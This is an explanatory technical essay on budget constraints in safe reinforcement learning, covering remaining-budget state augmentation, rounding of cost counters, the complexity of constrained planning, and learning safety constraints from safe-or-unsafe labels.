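Limiting the cost of every run can give very different results from limiting the average. In one task, a simulated robot must reach a goal next to a hazard with a budget of 20. An established algorithm for average constraints kept the mean cost at 17.9 during training, but about one run in ten had a cost of 52 or more. With the remaining budget in the state and the penalty in the cost, the mean was 0.2 and the 99th percentile was zero. The robot's average reward was slightly lower, at 2.77 compared with 2.93. The robot left nearly all of its budget unused even though it could see how much remained, so a low cost alone doesn't show that an agent is missing information.

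An agent that sees its budget can also work with a new one without retraining. Agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well on budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, apart from some runs that broke the limit. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the limit more reliably. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses this flexibility during training with a method called Simmer, which starts with a strict budget and loosens it as long as the agent stays within it. On a pendulum task, Simmer reduced the number of runs that broke the limit during training, although there was still a burst of violations at the start.

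### Taking the budget out of view

Sootla and colleagues removed the parts of Sauté RL one at a time to find out what each contributes. The main test was a double pendulum, two linked poles that the agent must keep balanced for up to 200 steps. The safety cost per step is 1 when the first pole leans 25 degrees to one side, and it falls to zero 50 degrees away from that angle in either direction. Standing upright adds 0.5 per step, so the budget of 40 would run out after only 80 upright steps. The researchers trained with five random seeds and evaluated each policy on 100 runs.

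With both parts in place, they also varied the penalty $n$. The table shows means, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. More negative task costs are better.

| Penalty $n$ | Task cost | Safety cost (budget 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −74.87 (−61.47, −86.67) | 37.56 (32.49, 39.68) |
| 10 | −71.68 (−64.34, −83.01) | 38.38 (36.84, 39.47) |
| 100 | −79.29 (−72.65, −91.18) | 37.71 (35.91, 39.69) |
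| 1,000 | −83.95 (−80.24, −89.16) | 38.15 (37.05, 39.40) |
| 10,000 | −78.95 (−67.24, −86.73) | 38.09 (36.94, 39.50) |
| 100,000 | −76.42 (−67.19, −85.81) | 37.92 (36.22, 39.45) |

When the agent could see how much of its budget remained, it used 94 to 96 percent of the budget on average, whatever the penalty. Even a penalty of $n=0$ worked fairly well, probably because the agent normally earns a reward at each step and still loses it when the penalty is zero. Very large penalties produced more outlying runs, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

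When the penalty was removed but the budget stayed visible, the agent behaved like one trained without any limit. It gained nothing by respecting the budget.

When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid the budget, the agent's safety costs were much lower and it did its task much worse. The paper shows these runs only as box plots, so the size of the loss is hard to state exactly. They suggest that the agent hedged by leaving part of its budget unspent. Like the driver without a display who always takes the back road, it could not tell a run with plenty of budget left from one with almost none, so it had to treat both as if little was left. The penalty also looked random from what the agent could observe, since the same action in the same position sometimes drew no penalty and sometimes a very large one.

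In a second test, the agent had to swing a single pendulum up from a hanging position. Hiding the budget did little damage. All evaluation runs began near the same position, so they had used similar amounts of the budget by the same stage. The agent could therefore infer roughly how much remained from the pendulum's motion. Similarly, the driver would not need a display if the first leg always took 2 litres.

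The paper's text and the plot caption differ on which plot shows which pendulum, but only the text's version fits this explanation. Sootla and colleagues add that experimenters can easily overlook the value of showing the agent its remaining budget. A test in which all runs start the same way tends to underestimate that value.

### Do average constraints need the budget too?

The Simmer paper by Sootla and colleagues argues that showing the agent its remaining budget is often crucial for average constraints as well. In its example, a robot must cross a hazardous region to reach a goal, and it uses up some of its budget every moment it is there. Two safe paths, green and blue, cross inside the region. If the robot reaches the crossing on the green path and continues on the blue one, it breaks the limit, so it needs to know which path it took to get there.

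To test this against Altman's result, suppose the green path uses 6 units of budget before the crossing and 2 after it, the blue path uses 2 before and 6 after, and the budget is 8. A robot that switches from green to blue then uses 12 units. But a robot that takes each first half equally often and chooses its second half by a coin toss has four equally likely totals of 8, 12, 4 and 8. These average 8, the same as for a robot that remembers its path and never switches. The example therefore shows why an almost-sure constraint can require memory, but not why an average constraint would.

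A robot that always takes the green path needs no memory, even if the limit must hold in every run. Memory matters only when something other than a fixed plan, such as a random starting point or exploration during training, determines which path the robot arrives on.

Sootla and colleagues also cite results from control theory in which the optimal policy depends on the remaining budget. These results do not contradict Altman either, because a problem with an average constraint can have several optimal policies. The driver who reads the display and the driver who tosses a coin are both optimal under the average constraint, but only the first keeps every trip within 10 litres.

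Their experiments are stronger evidence, but for a different claim, that a good policy is easier to learn when the agent can see its budget. Altman's theorem does not address ease of learning. On the pendulum swing-up, a standard algorithm for average constraints had trouble converging when it could not see the budget, but kept the average cost within the limit almost throughout training when it could. In a task with a hazard in front of the goal, a more advanced algorithm also trained more stably and found safer policies when it could see the budget. Each comparison used three seeds, and Sootla and colleagues say that tuning would have improved the standard algorithm.

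Hiding the remaining budget might make learning harder for at least two reasons. An agent that can't see its budget learns whether it has overspent only after the run, while one that can see it can connect each cost to the limit as the cost occurs. An agent that can't see the time can also use its remaining budget to decide when to change its behaviour. In the speed-limit tasks of Moghimi and Ávila Pires, agents often used up their budget early at unsafe speeds and then switched to safe behaviour. An agent that sees neither the time nor its budget has no signal for that switch.

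Moghimi and Ávila Pires also tested an average constraint with and without letting the agent see its remaining budget, using five seeds and 1,000 evaluation runs for each. In their eight navigation tasks with a simple point-shaped robot and a cost limit of 25, seeing the budget led to higher rewards in three tasks and lower rewards in five. It also led to a lower average cost in seven of the eight. The largest difference was in a task where the robot moves in circles. The average cost there was 26.5 with the budget visible and 54.9 without it, for almost the same reward. Moghimi and Ávila Pires judge the two versions similar overall, with improvements in some cases. This fits Altman's result better than it fits the claim that the budget is often crucial, although hiding the budget can make an average constraint harder to meet in practice.

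### Showing the agent a price

Most algorithms for average constraints never use a running budget. They subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and adjust $\lambda$, a *Lagrange multiplier*, during training until the average cost meets the limit. In 2021, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proposed continuing to update $\lambda$ while the agent acts and including it in the agent's observations.

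For a cost that may average at most $b$ per step, their update amounts to

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\eta\,(\bar l_k-b)\big]_+ ,$$

where $\bar l_k$ is the average cost over the latest stretch of steps, $\eta$ is a small step size and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The price rises after overspending and falls after saving.

Suppose, for example, that a courier earns 10 on a fast day at a cost of 4, and 6 on a slow day at no cost, with an average allowance of 1 per day for costs. At any fixed price below 1, the courier should always drive fast, which exceeds the allowance. At any fixed price above 1, the courier should always drive slowly, which leaves the allowance unused. At exactly 1 both are equally good, so the price doesn't determine how often to do either. With $\eta=0.1$ and a starting price of 0.95, the courier drives fast on the first day and the price rises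 to 1.25. Three slow days bring it back to 0.95 and the cycle repeats, so the courier drives fast one day in four, which uses the allowance exactly.

As long as this price stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the amount by which past spending exceeds the allowance so far, so it is a running account in different units. However, once the price reaches zero, further savings no longer lower it, and it changes only after the agent has spent. If the courier had a fixed total of 3 for the week, the first fast day would already break the limit.

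This method's guarantee applies to averages over an indefinitely long run. Sootla and colleagues find the remaining budget a more intuitive indicator of risk within a single run than the Lagrange multiplier. They also question whether the algorithm trains a policy that meets the constraint with probability one.

### Seeing the budget is not enough

Like Sauté RL, the method of Jiang and colleagues shows the agent its past costs and penalizes overruns, but its penalty grows with the total cost. In Sauté RL, an agent that has just crossed the limit faces the same penalty per step whether it then incurs a little more cost or a lot more. With a growing penalty, the agent also learns to keep an overrun small.

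The experiments compared three versions of a learning algorithm: the original, one that also saw the cost so far, and one that saw the cost so far and faced the penalty. When possible, the second version also chose only actions that kept the cost so far plus the estimated future cost within the limit. The first test was an eight-by-eight grid with 18 pits, where each pit costs between 1 and 1.5 and the limit on the average total cost is 2. The agent earns 100 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step, which favors the short route past the pits. Only the version with both the cost so far and the penalty did well and met the constraint.

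In the second test, the agent drove on a four-lane highway with a limit on how long it could exceed a given speed in the rightmost lane. The version that saw the cost without facing a penalty learned to drive safely but too cautiously, and adding the penalty corrected this. Jiang and colleagues report both comparisons as curves over five runs.

These tests show that the record of costs was not enough without the penalty. They cannot show whether the agent needed the record, because no version had the penalty without the record. Sauté RL's double pendulum experiment included that version, so it is more useful for judging the effect of a hidden budget.

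Moghimi and Ávila Pires changed the constraint itself. Instead of limiting the average cost, their main method limits the average excess over the budget $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-b,\,0)\big]\le 0,$$

where $C$ is the total cost of a run. The excess is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the total stays within the budget with probability one. This is therefore an almost-sure constraint in another form. In practice the algorithm allows a tiny tolerance and works with estimates, so some overruns remain. For a car-like robot with a budget of 25, the results were:

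| Constraint | Budget in view | Reward | Average cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | No | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% |
| Average cost | Yes | 36.8 | 21.1 | 33% |
| Average excess | Yes | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Average excess, random budgets in training | Yes | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% |

Under the average constraint, seeing the budget did not make overruns rarer. The agent had no reason to use the budget to avoid individual overruns, since a run under budget made up for one over budget. Only the stricter constraint reduced overruns, and it also lowered the reward somewhat. Moghimi and Ávila Pires did not test hiding the budget from an agent under the stricter constraint.

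### When the exact remaining budget is the wrong number

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use the budget to rule out actions before the agent takes them. Their agents learn from a fixed set of recorded data, such as past ship movements in the Singapore Strait, where learning by trial and error would be too dangerous. For each state $s$ and budget $\delta$, the permitted actions are

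$$A(s,\delta)=\{a: Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta\},$$

where $Q_C^*(s,a)$ is the lowest expected future cost after action $a$. The agent then maximizes its reward among these actions. If the outcome of every action is certain, the designer can start with the full budget and update it by the same rule as in Sauté RL.

Brahmanage and Kumar say that tracking the exact remaining budget does not work when outcomes are uncertain, and they track a different quantity in that case. To see how tracking the budget can fail, suppose an agent has 10 units left and considers an action that uses none of them. The action is equally likely to lead to a state where the agent will need at least 4 units or to one where it will need at least 14. The expected minimum is 9, so a rule that compares it with the remaining budget permits the action. If the agent reaches the second state, it still has 10 units but needs at least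 14, so the rule permits no further action.

The average constraint is safe because the good outcome leaves 6 units to spare. An agent could cover both outcomes if its allowance became 15 after bad luck and 5 after good luck, which still averages 10. Under an average constraint, an allowance that depends on luck is therefore more useful than the exact remaining budget, which can be misleading. Under an almost-sure constraint, the rule should have used the worst possible future cost instead of the expected one, and so should not have permitted the action.

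The scale of the budget can also matter. With a discount factor of 0.99, the update in Sauté RL multiplies an untouched budget by about 2.7 over 100 steps and by about 150 over 500. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that agents did substantially worse with such a discounted record than with a plain sum of past costs. They suggest that the plain sum is easier to learn from because it covers a smaller range and matches the undiscounted total used to score the agent in the benchmark. The experiments in Sauté RL also used plain subtraction.

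### A budget tracker for generated text

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies Sauté RL's construction to a language model while it writes an answer. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word). A separate safety model assigns costs to the unfinished answer, and a tracker subtracts them from a budget using the same update rule. Once the budget runs out, the answer incurs a very large penalty.

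InferenceGuard leaves the language model unchanged and chooses among several possible continuations. In one version, a small network called a critic uses the language model's internal state and the remaining budget to estimate how good each continuation is. The critic receives the budget directly as a number, so this part of its input loses no precision.

Unlike the driver without a display, a language model always has access to its whole history. The text so far determines the cost so far, so in principle the tracker adds no information. But without the tracker, the critic would have to infer the cost from the model's internal state.

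Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the problem with the infinite penalty is safe with probability one if its expected cost is finite. "Safe" here means within the budget according to the safety model, so a harmful answer that the safety model misses still counts as safe. The practical system replaces the infinite penalty with a large number and searches only some of the possible continuations. Its safety rate was 100 percent with Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety, but 91.04 percent with the less carefully trained Alpaca-7B, so the guarantee does not carry over to the practical system.

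### A hidden budget and a coarse one

The experiments that hide the budget compare showing the agent an exact number with showing it no number, so they don't test less precise signals. The driver at the junction needs only one bit, whether the first leg used a little or a lot of the budget, to do as well as with an exact display. The double-pendulum agent might also have done almost as well if it had seen the budget as one of a few levels, but Sootla and colleagues did not test this.

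Their result suggests an upper limit on the loss from a coarse budget signal. By the imitation argument behind Blackwell's theorem, the best policy with a coarse signal loses no more than the best policy with a hidden budget under the same constraint. But a learning agent may not find the best policy for its signal. The limit also doesn't determine how far an agent can round its budget before the loss becomes noticeable.

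Two other experiments by Moghimi and Ávila Pires come closer to testing coarseness. In one, a car-like robot incurred separate costs for entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases. The usual benchmark adds these together, which hides how much of the budget each one used. A version with a separate budget of 15 for each cost earned a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, while the version with a single total earned 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. The version with separate budgets also had a separate critic and penalty weight for each cost, so the finer signal may not explain the whole improvement.

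In the other experiment, they varied how many starting budgets between 0 and 30 the agent trained on, each with its own price. As the number of budgets rose from 4 to 13 to 31, the reward at a budget of 5 rose from 0.1 to 25.4 to 30.1, and the reward at a budget of 25 rose from 28.9 to 31.7 to 33.3. Part of the improvement could come from a price that fits the tested budget more closely. But all three training sets included a budget of 0, and the reward there still rose from 1.5 to 17.9 to 26.2, so the agent also seems to have learned from the greater variety. The agent saw its exact remaining budget in all three cases, so the experiment tests the effect of training on fewer budgets rather than the effect of seeing the budget imprecisely.

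## How coarsely a running total can be counted

An agent's view of its remaining budget can lose precision when a counter rounds each amount before adding it to the total, or when a display rounds the total before the agent sees it. Rounding each amount makes the agent's view far less accurate, because the errors add up.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 and up to 300 steps, and each step costs 0.04. The agent stops as soon as the total it sees reaches 10.

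| What the counter adds | What the agent sees | Steps taken | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cost | Exact total | 250 | 10 |
| Cost rounded to the nearest 0.1 | The counter | 300 | 12 |
| Cost rounded up to the next 0.1 | The counter | 100 | 4 |
| Exact cost | Total rounded up to the next 0.1 | 248 | 9.92 |
| Exact cost | Total rounded up to the next whole unit | 226 | 9.04 |

Rounding each cost to the nearest 0.1 turns it into zero, so the counter still shows zero when the agent has spent 12. Rounding each cost up turns it into 0.1 and stops the agent with 6 units unspent. If the counter keeps the exact total and only the display rounds up to the next 0.1, the display is never more than 0.1 too high, however many steps the agent takes.

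Rounding to the nearest 0.1 works better when costs vary, because the errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the counter is typically off by about 0.5 after 300 steps. In the worst case it is off by 15, and an agent could cause this deliberately by keeping each step's cost just under 0.05.

Rounding the total instead of the costs doesn't help if the counter stores only the rounded total. Adding 0.04 to a stored total of 0 and rounding the result gives 0 again.

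### How many levels each kind of rounding needs

Let $B$ be the budget and $H$ the number of steps, and suppose the counter rounds each cost up to a multiple of $\ell$. Each step then adds less than $\ell$ too much, so after $H$ steps the counter is less than $H\ell$ too high. To waste at most a fraction $e$ of the budget, the designer needs

$$H\ell\le eB,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{B}{\ell}\ge\frac{H}{e}.$$

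The ratio $B/\ell$ is the number of levels between zero and the budget. To waste at most 10 percent of the budget over 300 steps, the counter needs 3,000 levels, each 1/300 wide. The waste can come close to that limit. For example, 300 costs of 0.0001 add up to 0.03, but the counter records each as 1/300, for a total of 1, a tenth of the budget.

If the counter keeps the exact total and the display rounds it up to a multiple of $eB$, the display is always less than $eB$ too high. The display then needs only $1/e$ levels, or 10 in this case, for any number of steps. The last row of the table shows such a display. If an action would fit, the agent refuses it only when it would leave less than 1 unit unspent.

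The $H/e$ rule assumes that every step can cause a rounding error. A cost of zero causes none, so if only 30 of the 300 steps have a nonzero cost, 300 levels are enough. Many costs also come in natural units, such as cents. If every cost is a whole number of hundredths, a counter with 1,001 levels from 0 to 10 is exact for any number of steps, with a third as many levels as the rule requires.

### Carrying the remainder forward

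A counter can record cost in coarse units without building up an error if it carries forward any cost it has not yet recorded. With units of 0.1 and a cost of 0.04 per step, this remainder grows from 0.04 to 0.08, then 0.12. The counter now records one unit and carries 0.02 forward. Two steps later the remainder reaches 0.1, and the counter records another unit. It records 0.2 every five steps, which is exactly the cost the agent incurs, and the recorded total is always less than 0.1 below the true total.

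However, storing the remainder also takes memory. The remainder and the recorded units together make up the exact total, so this method reduces the number of levels in the display but not in the counter. Rounding the remainder recreates the original problem in smaller units.

A counter can avoid storing a remainder by rounding at random. For a cost of 0.04, it records 0.1 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. After 250 such steps, the recorded total averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.77. This is good enough for an average constraint but not for an almost-sure one, since in some runs the counter records far too little.

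### Planning for every possible total

Adding exact costs takes little computation, so designers seldom need to round them just to keep a running total. Rounding becomes useful when designers want to compute in advance the best action for every combination of state and total.

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for an *anytime constraint*, which requires the running total to stay within the budget at every step with probability one:

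$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le B\ \text{ for all } k\le H\Big]=1 .$$

If costs are never negative, limiting the running total at every step is the same as placing an almost-sure constraint on the final total. The two differ when the agent can earn back some of its budget. McMahan and Zhu treat refuelling as a negative cost, so a car with a 10-litre tank that burns 12 litres and takes on 5 along the way has a final total of 7, but it may have run out of fuel before it reached the filling station.

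The exact method adds the running total to the state. It starts from the initial state with a total of zero and lists every pair of state and total that the agent can reach through actions that cannot push the total over the budget. Ordinary planning over these pairs then finds an optimal policy. The planning time is proportional to $D$, the largest number of different totals possible at any one step.

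$D$ can be enormous. If the agent can accept or decline one cost at each step, and the costs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every selection gives a different total. Twenty steps allow about a million totals, and 300 steps allow more than $10^{90}$.

A better algorithm probably cannot avoid this difficulty in general, because the task includes the *knapsack problem*, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each step offers one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. McMahan and Zhu use this to prove that finding an optimal policy is *NP-hard*, even with one state, two actions, whole-number costs and no randomness. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

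The hard cases need costs with many digits. If each cost has at most $k$ bits and there is one budget, then

$$D\le H\,2^{k+1}.$$

With 8-bit costs and 300 steps, there are at most 153,600 different running totals. Costs that double at each step (1, 2, 4, 8, and so on) can exceed this limit only because the 300th cost needs 300 bits. Planning takes polynomial time as long as the number of bits per cost grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size.

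### Overrunning the budget or losing reward

To limit the number of digits, McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of $\ell$. The recorded total is never too high, and after $h$ steps it is at most $h\ell$ too low. (The method treats very low totals separately, since they are so far below the budget that the agent can no longer exceed it.) Any policy that keeps the true total within the budget also keeps the recorded total within it. The best policy for the rounded problem therefore earns at least as much as the true optimum, but it may exceed the budget by up to $H\ell$. This guarantee requires only that the costs have an upper bound $c^{\max}$.

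The designer can choose $\ell$ to suit the tolerable overrun. Setting $\ell=\epsilon B/H$ keeps the total below $B(1+\epsilon)$. If all costs are positive, the number of levels is then proportional to $H/\epsilon$, as in the rule for rounding up. If costs can be negative, the agent can build up large reserves, and the counter may need as many as

$$\frac{Hc^{\max}}{\ell}+2$$

levels. With a budget of 10, 300 steps, $\epsilon=0.1$ and single costs of up to 10, that is about 900,000 instead of 3,000. The method runs in polynomial time unless the largest cost is extremely large compared with both the budget and the size of the problem. McMahan and Zhu prove that some condition of this kind is necessary.

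When an overrun is unacceptable, the designer can run the same method with a budget of $B/(1+\epsilon)$, here about 9.09, so that any overrun still fits within 10. But the agent may then lose nearly all its reward. If the only valuable action uses exactly 10, an agent with a budget of 9.09 can never take it. A display that rounds up can have the same effect, so limiting wasted budget does not limit lost reward.

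McMahan and Zhu tested how much reward the smaller budget loses on knapsack problems with random values and costs between 0 and 1. With up to 14 steps, the agent still got the best possible reward in nearly every trial. The trials with a budget of 10, one of the two they used, are weak evidence because the costs of 14 steps add up to only about 7, so the agent could usually take every item without exceeding the budget.

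Their trials with up to 50 steps are more informative. They compared the version that may exceed the budget, which earns at least the optimum, with the strict version, which earns at most the optimum. The two earned similar amounts even in the worst of ten trials, so the strict version must have earned close to the optimum. However, random costs rarely make the best plan fit the budget exactly, so the experiment tests ordinary cases rather than the worst ones.

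Rounding was also much faster. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while rounding with $\epsilon=0.1$ took two seconds for 100 steps.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) avoids the overrun for a single budget by rounding rewards instead of costs. Planning usually maximizes the reward an agent can earn within a given budget, but this method minimizes the cost of earning a given reward. The agent tracks the expected reward it still has to earn. Because the costs stay exact, the policy does not exceed the budget, and an action that costs exactly 10 remains available.

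Its reward falls short of the optimum by at most a chosen amount $\epsilon$ if rewards are not extremely large, or by at most a fraction $\epsilon$ if rewards are never negative. But the bound on the running time grows with $H^7$, which is about $2\times10^{17}$ for 300 steps. The corresponding factor for rounding positive costs is $H^3$, or 27 million. Strict limits and near-optimal rewards can therefore be achieved together in polynomial time, but the method may be impractical for long tasks.

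### The smallest budget that keeps an action safe

When costs come in whole units, the number of levels may not depend on the number of steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that suffers zero or one unit of damage at each step and may suffer at most $\Delta$ units in total. Adding the remaining budget to the state multiplies the number of states by $\Delta+1$. For $\Delta=5$, the budget has six levels, whether the task has 300 steps or a million.

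Even so, the agent may have to learn separately for each remaining budget which actions are safe. The same researchers called this "a seemingly big price" in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021). The later paper reduces it to one number for each state and action, the *minimal budget* $k_*(s,a)$. This is the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of respecting the limit afterwards. One number is enough because a larger budget never makes a safe action unsafe. The minimal budgets satisfy

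$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s'}\Big[\mathbf 1_d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Big],$$

where the maximum covers every state $s'$ that can follow, and $\mathbf 1_d$ is 1 if damage is possible on the way there and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot at a junction can take a rough path or a smooth one. The rough path may damage it once and leads to a bridge, where even the best action may damage it again, so the minimal budget for this path is $1+1=2$. The smooth path never causes damage but may lead home or to the same bridge, so its minimal budget is 1.

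To stay safe at the junction, the robot only needs to know whether its remaining budget is 0, 1, or at least 2. It may need a finer signal to earn the most reward, since budgets of 2 and 5 permit the same actions now but may permit different ones later.

The agent can learn minimal budgets from relatively little data, because it needs to know only which outcomes are possible and not how likely they are. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\mu$, then

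$$N\ge\frac1\mu\ln\frac{2S^2A}{\delta}$$

trials of each action in each state are enough with probability $1-\delta$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\mu=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 1,430 trials. The formula assumes that the learner can try any action in any state, as in a simulator. If some kinds of damage are rarer than $\mu$, the learner may miss them and set the minimal budget too low.

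### Tasks without a fixed end

If a task never ends, $H$ is infinite and the $H/e$ rule gives no usable number. When later costs are discounted, McMahan and Zhu cut the task off once the remaining costs total too little to matter. With costs of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted costs after about 690 steps add up to less than 0.1. The designer can then use 690 for $H$ and add 0.1 to the allowed error.

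Yu and colleagues limit the long-run cost per step without discounting. Over $T$ steps, their algorithm tracks how far the total cost is above or below the allowance so far. After each step it rounds this difference to the nearest multiple of $1/\sqrt T$ between $-2T$ and $2T$. This gives at most $4T^{3/2}+1$ levels, or about four million for 10,000 steps. The rounding errors can add up to as much as 50 over those steps. This is acceptable because the algorithm's guarantee already allows a total violation that grows roughly with $\sqrt T$, so the violation per step still shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

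A display that rounded an exact total to multiples of $\sqrt T$ would need only about 400 levels over the same range. But the algorithm plans over the rounded totals, so it must compute each from the previous one, and the coarse display does not contain enough information for that.

The extra levels require more computing time but no more experience. Because the agent knows the costs of its actions, it can compute how each action changes the total, and whatever it learns about the environment applies at every total. The number of levels therefore does not appear in the bounds on lost reward and violation, although the running time grows with $T^{5/2}$. McMahan and Zhu combine their method with a general-purpose learning algorithm that does not use this structure, and the amount of data they need grows in proportion to $D$.

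### Several budgets at once

Planning with several budgets takes far more memory than counting them. A counter with 3,000 levels needs 12 bits, so two counters need 24. But a planner needs an entry for every combination of totals, which is 9 million entries for two budgets and 27 billion for three. If the agent sees each total on a ten-level display, there are only 100 combinations for two budgets and 1,000 for three. Brahmanage and Kumar extend their method to several costs by adding a separate budget for each to the state, so the number of combinations grows in the same way.

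With two strict limits, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this with the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each step, the agent must charge the next number to one of two budgets, each equal to half the total. With the numbers 6, 3, 2, 5 and 4, each budget is 10. An agent that charges 6 and 3 to the same budget has failed, because the other three numbers add up to 11 and none fits in the 1 unit left in that budget. Rounding rewards does not help, because the difficulty is in respecting the limits, not in earning the most reward.

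The problem becomes tractable if small overruns are acceptable. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that matches the optimal reward and exceeds the limits by at most a chosen $\epsilon$. It handles average, almost-sure and anytime constraints, limits on the probability of an overrun, and combinations of these. The paper's lay summary describes a vehicle that must never run out of fuel, must limit its average carbon dioxide emissions, and may exceed its limit on wear only with a small probability. In the example with five numbers, a tolerance of 1 would be enough for the agent that charged 6 and 3 to the same budget, since it could charge the remaining 11 to the other.

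## Learning where a limit lies from safe-or-unsafe labels

Planning with a budget requires a known cost for every action, but sometimes nobody can specify the costs. The owner of a cleaning robot knows that it should not roll down the stairs or over a power cable, but has no formula for recognizing these situations in the robot's camera images. The robot must then learn its constraint from feedback, such as the owner's judgement of whether each action was safe.

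Safe-or-unsafe labels can be coarse feedback even when the status signal is exact. For example, a robot may know its position to the millimetre without knowing where the stairs begin.

### How much ground one reading certifies

Suppose a robot must never stand on a slope steeper than 20 degrees, and knows that the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. Let $h$ be the number of degrees left before the limit. If the robot measures a slope of 12 degrees, $h$ is 8, so no point within 4 metres can break the limit. In general, if $h$ changes by at most $K$ per metre, then

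$$h(x')\ge h(x)-K\|x'-x\|\ge0\quad\text{whenever}\quad \|x'-x\|\le \frac{h(x)}{K}.$$

From a "safe" label at the same place, the robot learns only that $h\ge0$. The slope there might be exactly 20 degrees, and the ground a centimetre away might be steeper, so the label certifies only that point, even though the robot knows $K$.

A safe label can also show that nearby points are safe if people call a point safe only when it is below the limit by some margin. If that margin is at least 0.2 degrees, each safe label shows that every point within 0.1 metres is safe. Covering a square of 10 by 10 metres then takes more than 3,000 labels, while the single reading of 12 degrees covers about 50 square metres. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) makes a similar assumption about demonstrations. It treats all states within a small distance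 of any state an expert visited as safe, which implies that the expert always kept a minimum distance from unsafe states.

Knowing the shape of the safe set helps much more. If the robot knows that a 100-metre path has a single boundary, with safe ground on one side and unsafe ground on the other, it can ask for a label at the midpoint of the uncertain stretch, and each label halves that stretch. Ten labels locate the boundary to within 0.1 metres. But someone has to judge points that the robot has not visited, because some of them will be unsafe.

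### Acting only where all candidates agree

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, turn this idea into a general algorithm, SABRE. The designer supplies a class of candidate safety functions, each of which classifies every action in every state as safe or unsafe. Each label rules out the candidates that contradict it. The agent takes an action only if all remaining candidates classify it as safe, and asks for labels where they disagree.

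Binary labels leave more room for disagreement about where a limit lies than numbers do. Suppose the agent knows that $h$ falls in a straight line with distance. Exact readings of 8 at 2 metres and 6 at 4 metres put the limit at 10 metres. If the agent has only the labels "safe" at 2 and 4 metres and "unsafe" at 15, the limit could be anywhere between 4 and 15 metres. In an illustration by Bennett and colleagues, even noisy numbers leave a much smaller region of disagreement than noiseless labels.

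Between runs, a person labels actions as safe or unsafe. The person can label any action in a state the agent has seen, including actions the agent has not tried. The agent can therefore learn that an action is unsafe without taking it. It also needs one policy it knows is safe, such as standing still, for situations where it is not sure that any other action is safe.

SABRE first rewards the agent for reaching states where the candidates disagree, while restricting it to policies already known to be safe. An agent that simply pursued its task and asked when in doubt might seldom reach the states where labels are most informative. Each new batch of labels adds policies to the safe set, and the agent can use them to explore further. Finally, SABRE searches this set for the policy that earns the most reward.

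Let $H$ be the length of a run, $A$ the number of actions and $\epsilon$ the reward the agent may fall short of the best safe policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors and terms for the complexity of the environment and the candidate class, the requirements grow like

$$\text{runs}\sim\frac{H^4}{\epsilon},\qquad \text{labels}\sim A\,H^2\log\frac1\epsilon ,$$

plus the runs that the underlying learning algorithm needs. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the first number by 100 but the second by only about 3. Labels are cheap here for the same reason as in the search along the path, since each batch of labels roughly halves the agent's chance of meeting a state it is unsure about.

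Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small task with five steps per run, in which the agent learns about safety fastest on a path with low rewards. Across 7,000 runs, SABRE took no unsafe actions, asked for labels on about 0.2 percent of the state-action pairs it met, and ended with a nearly optimal policy.

The safety guarantee is absolute, but it requires the true safety function to be in the class and every label to be correct. A single wrong label rules out the true function, and the agent may then become certain of something false. The experiment met both conditions, so it could not reveal this problem.

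### Estimating a distance from noisy labels

LoBiSaRL, an algorithm from 2024, allows for noisy labels and does not assume that a safe action is always available. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, point out that even a Formula One driver has no safe action one metre from a brick wall at 100 km/h. Their algorithm uses a *generalized linear model*, in which the probability of a "safe" label depends on a hidden score $f$:

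$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)=\mu\big(f(s,a)\big),\qquad f(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot w .$$

The designer supplies the features $\phi$, and the agent learns the weights $w$. A common choice for $\mu$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-f})$, which gives a 50 percent chance of a "safe" label at $f=0$ and 95 percent at $f=3$.

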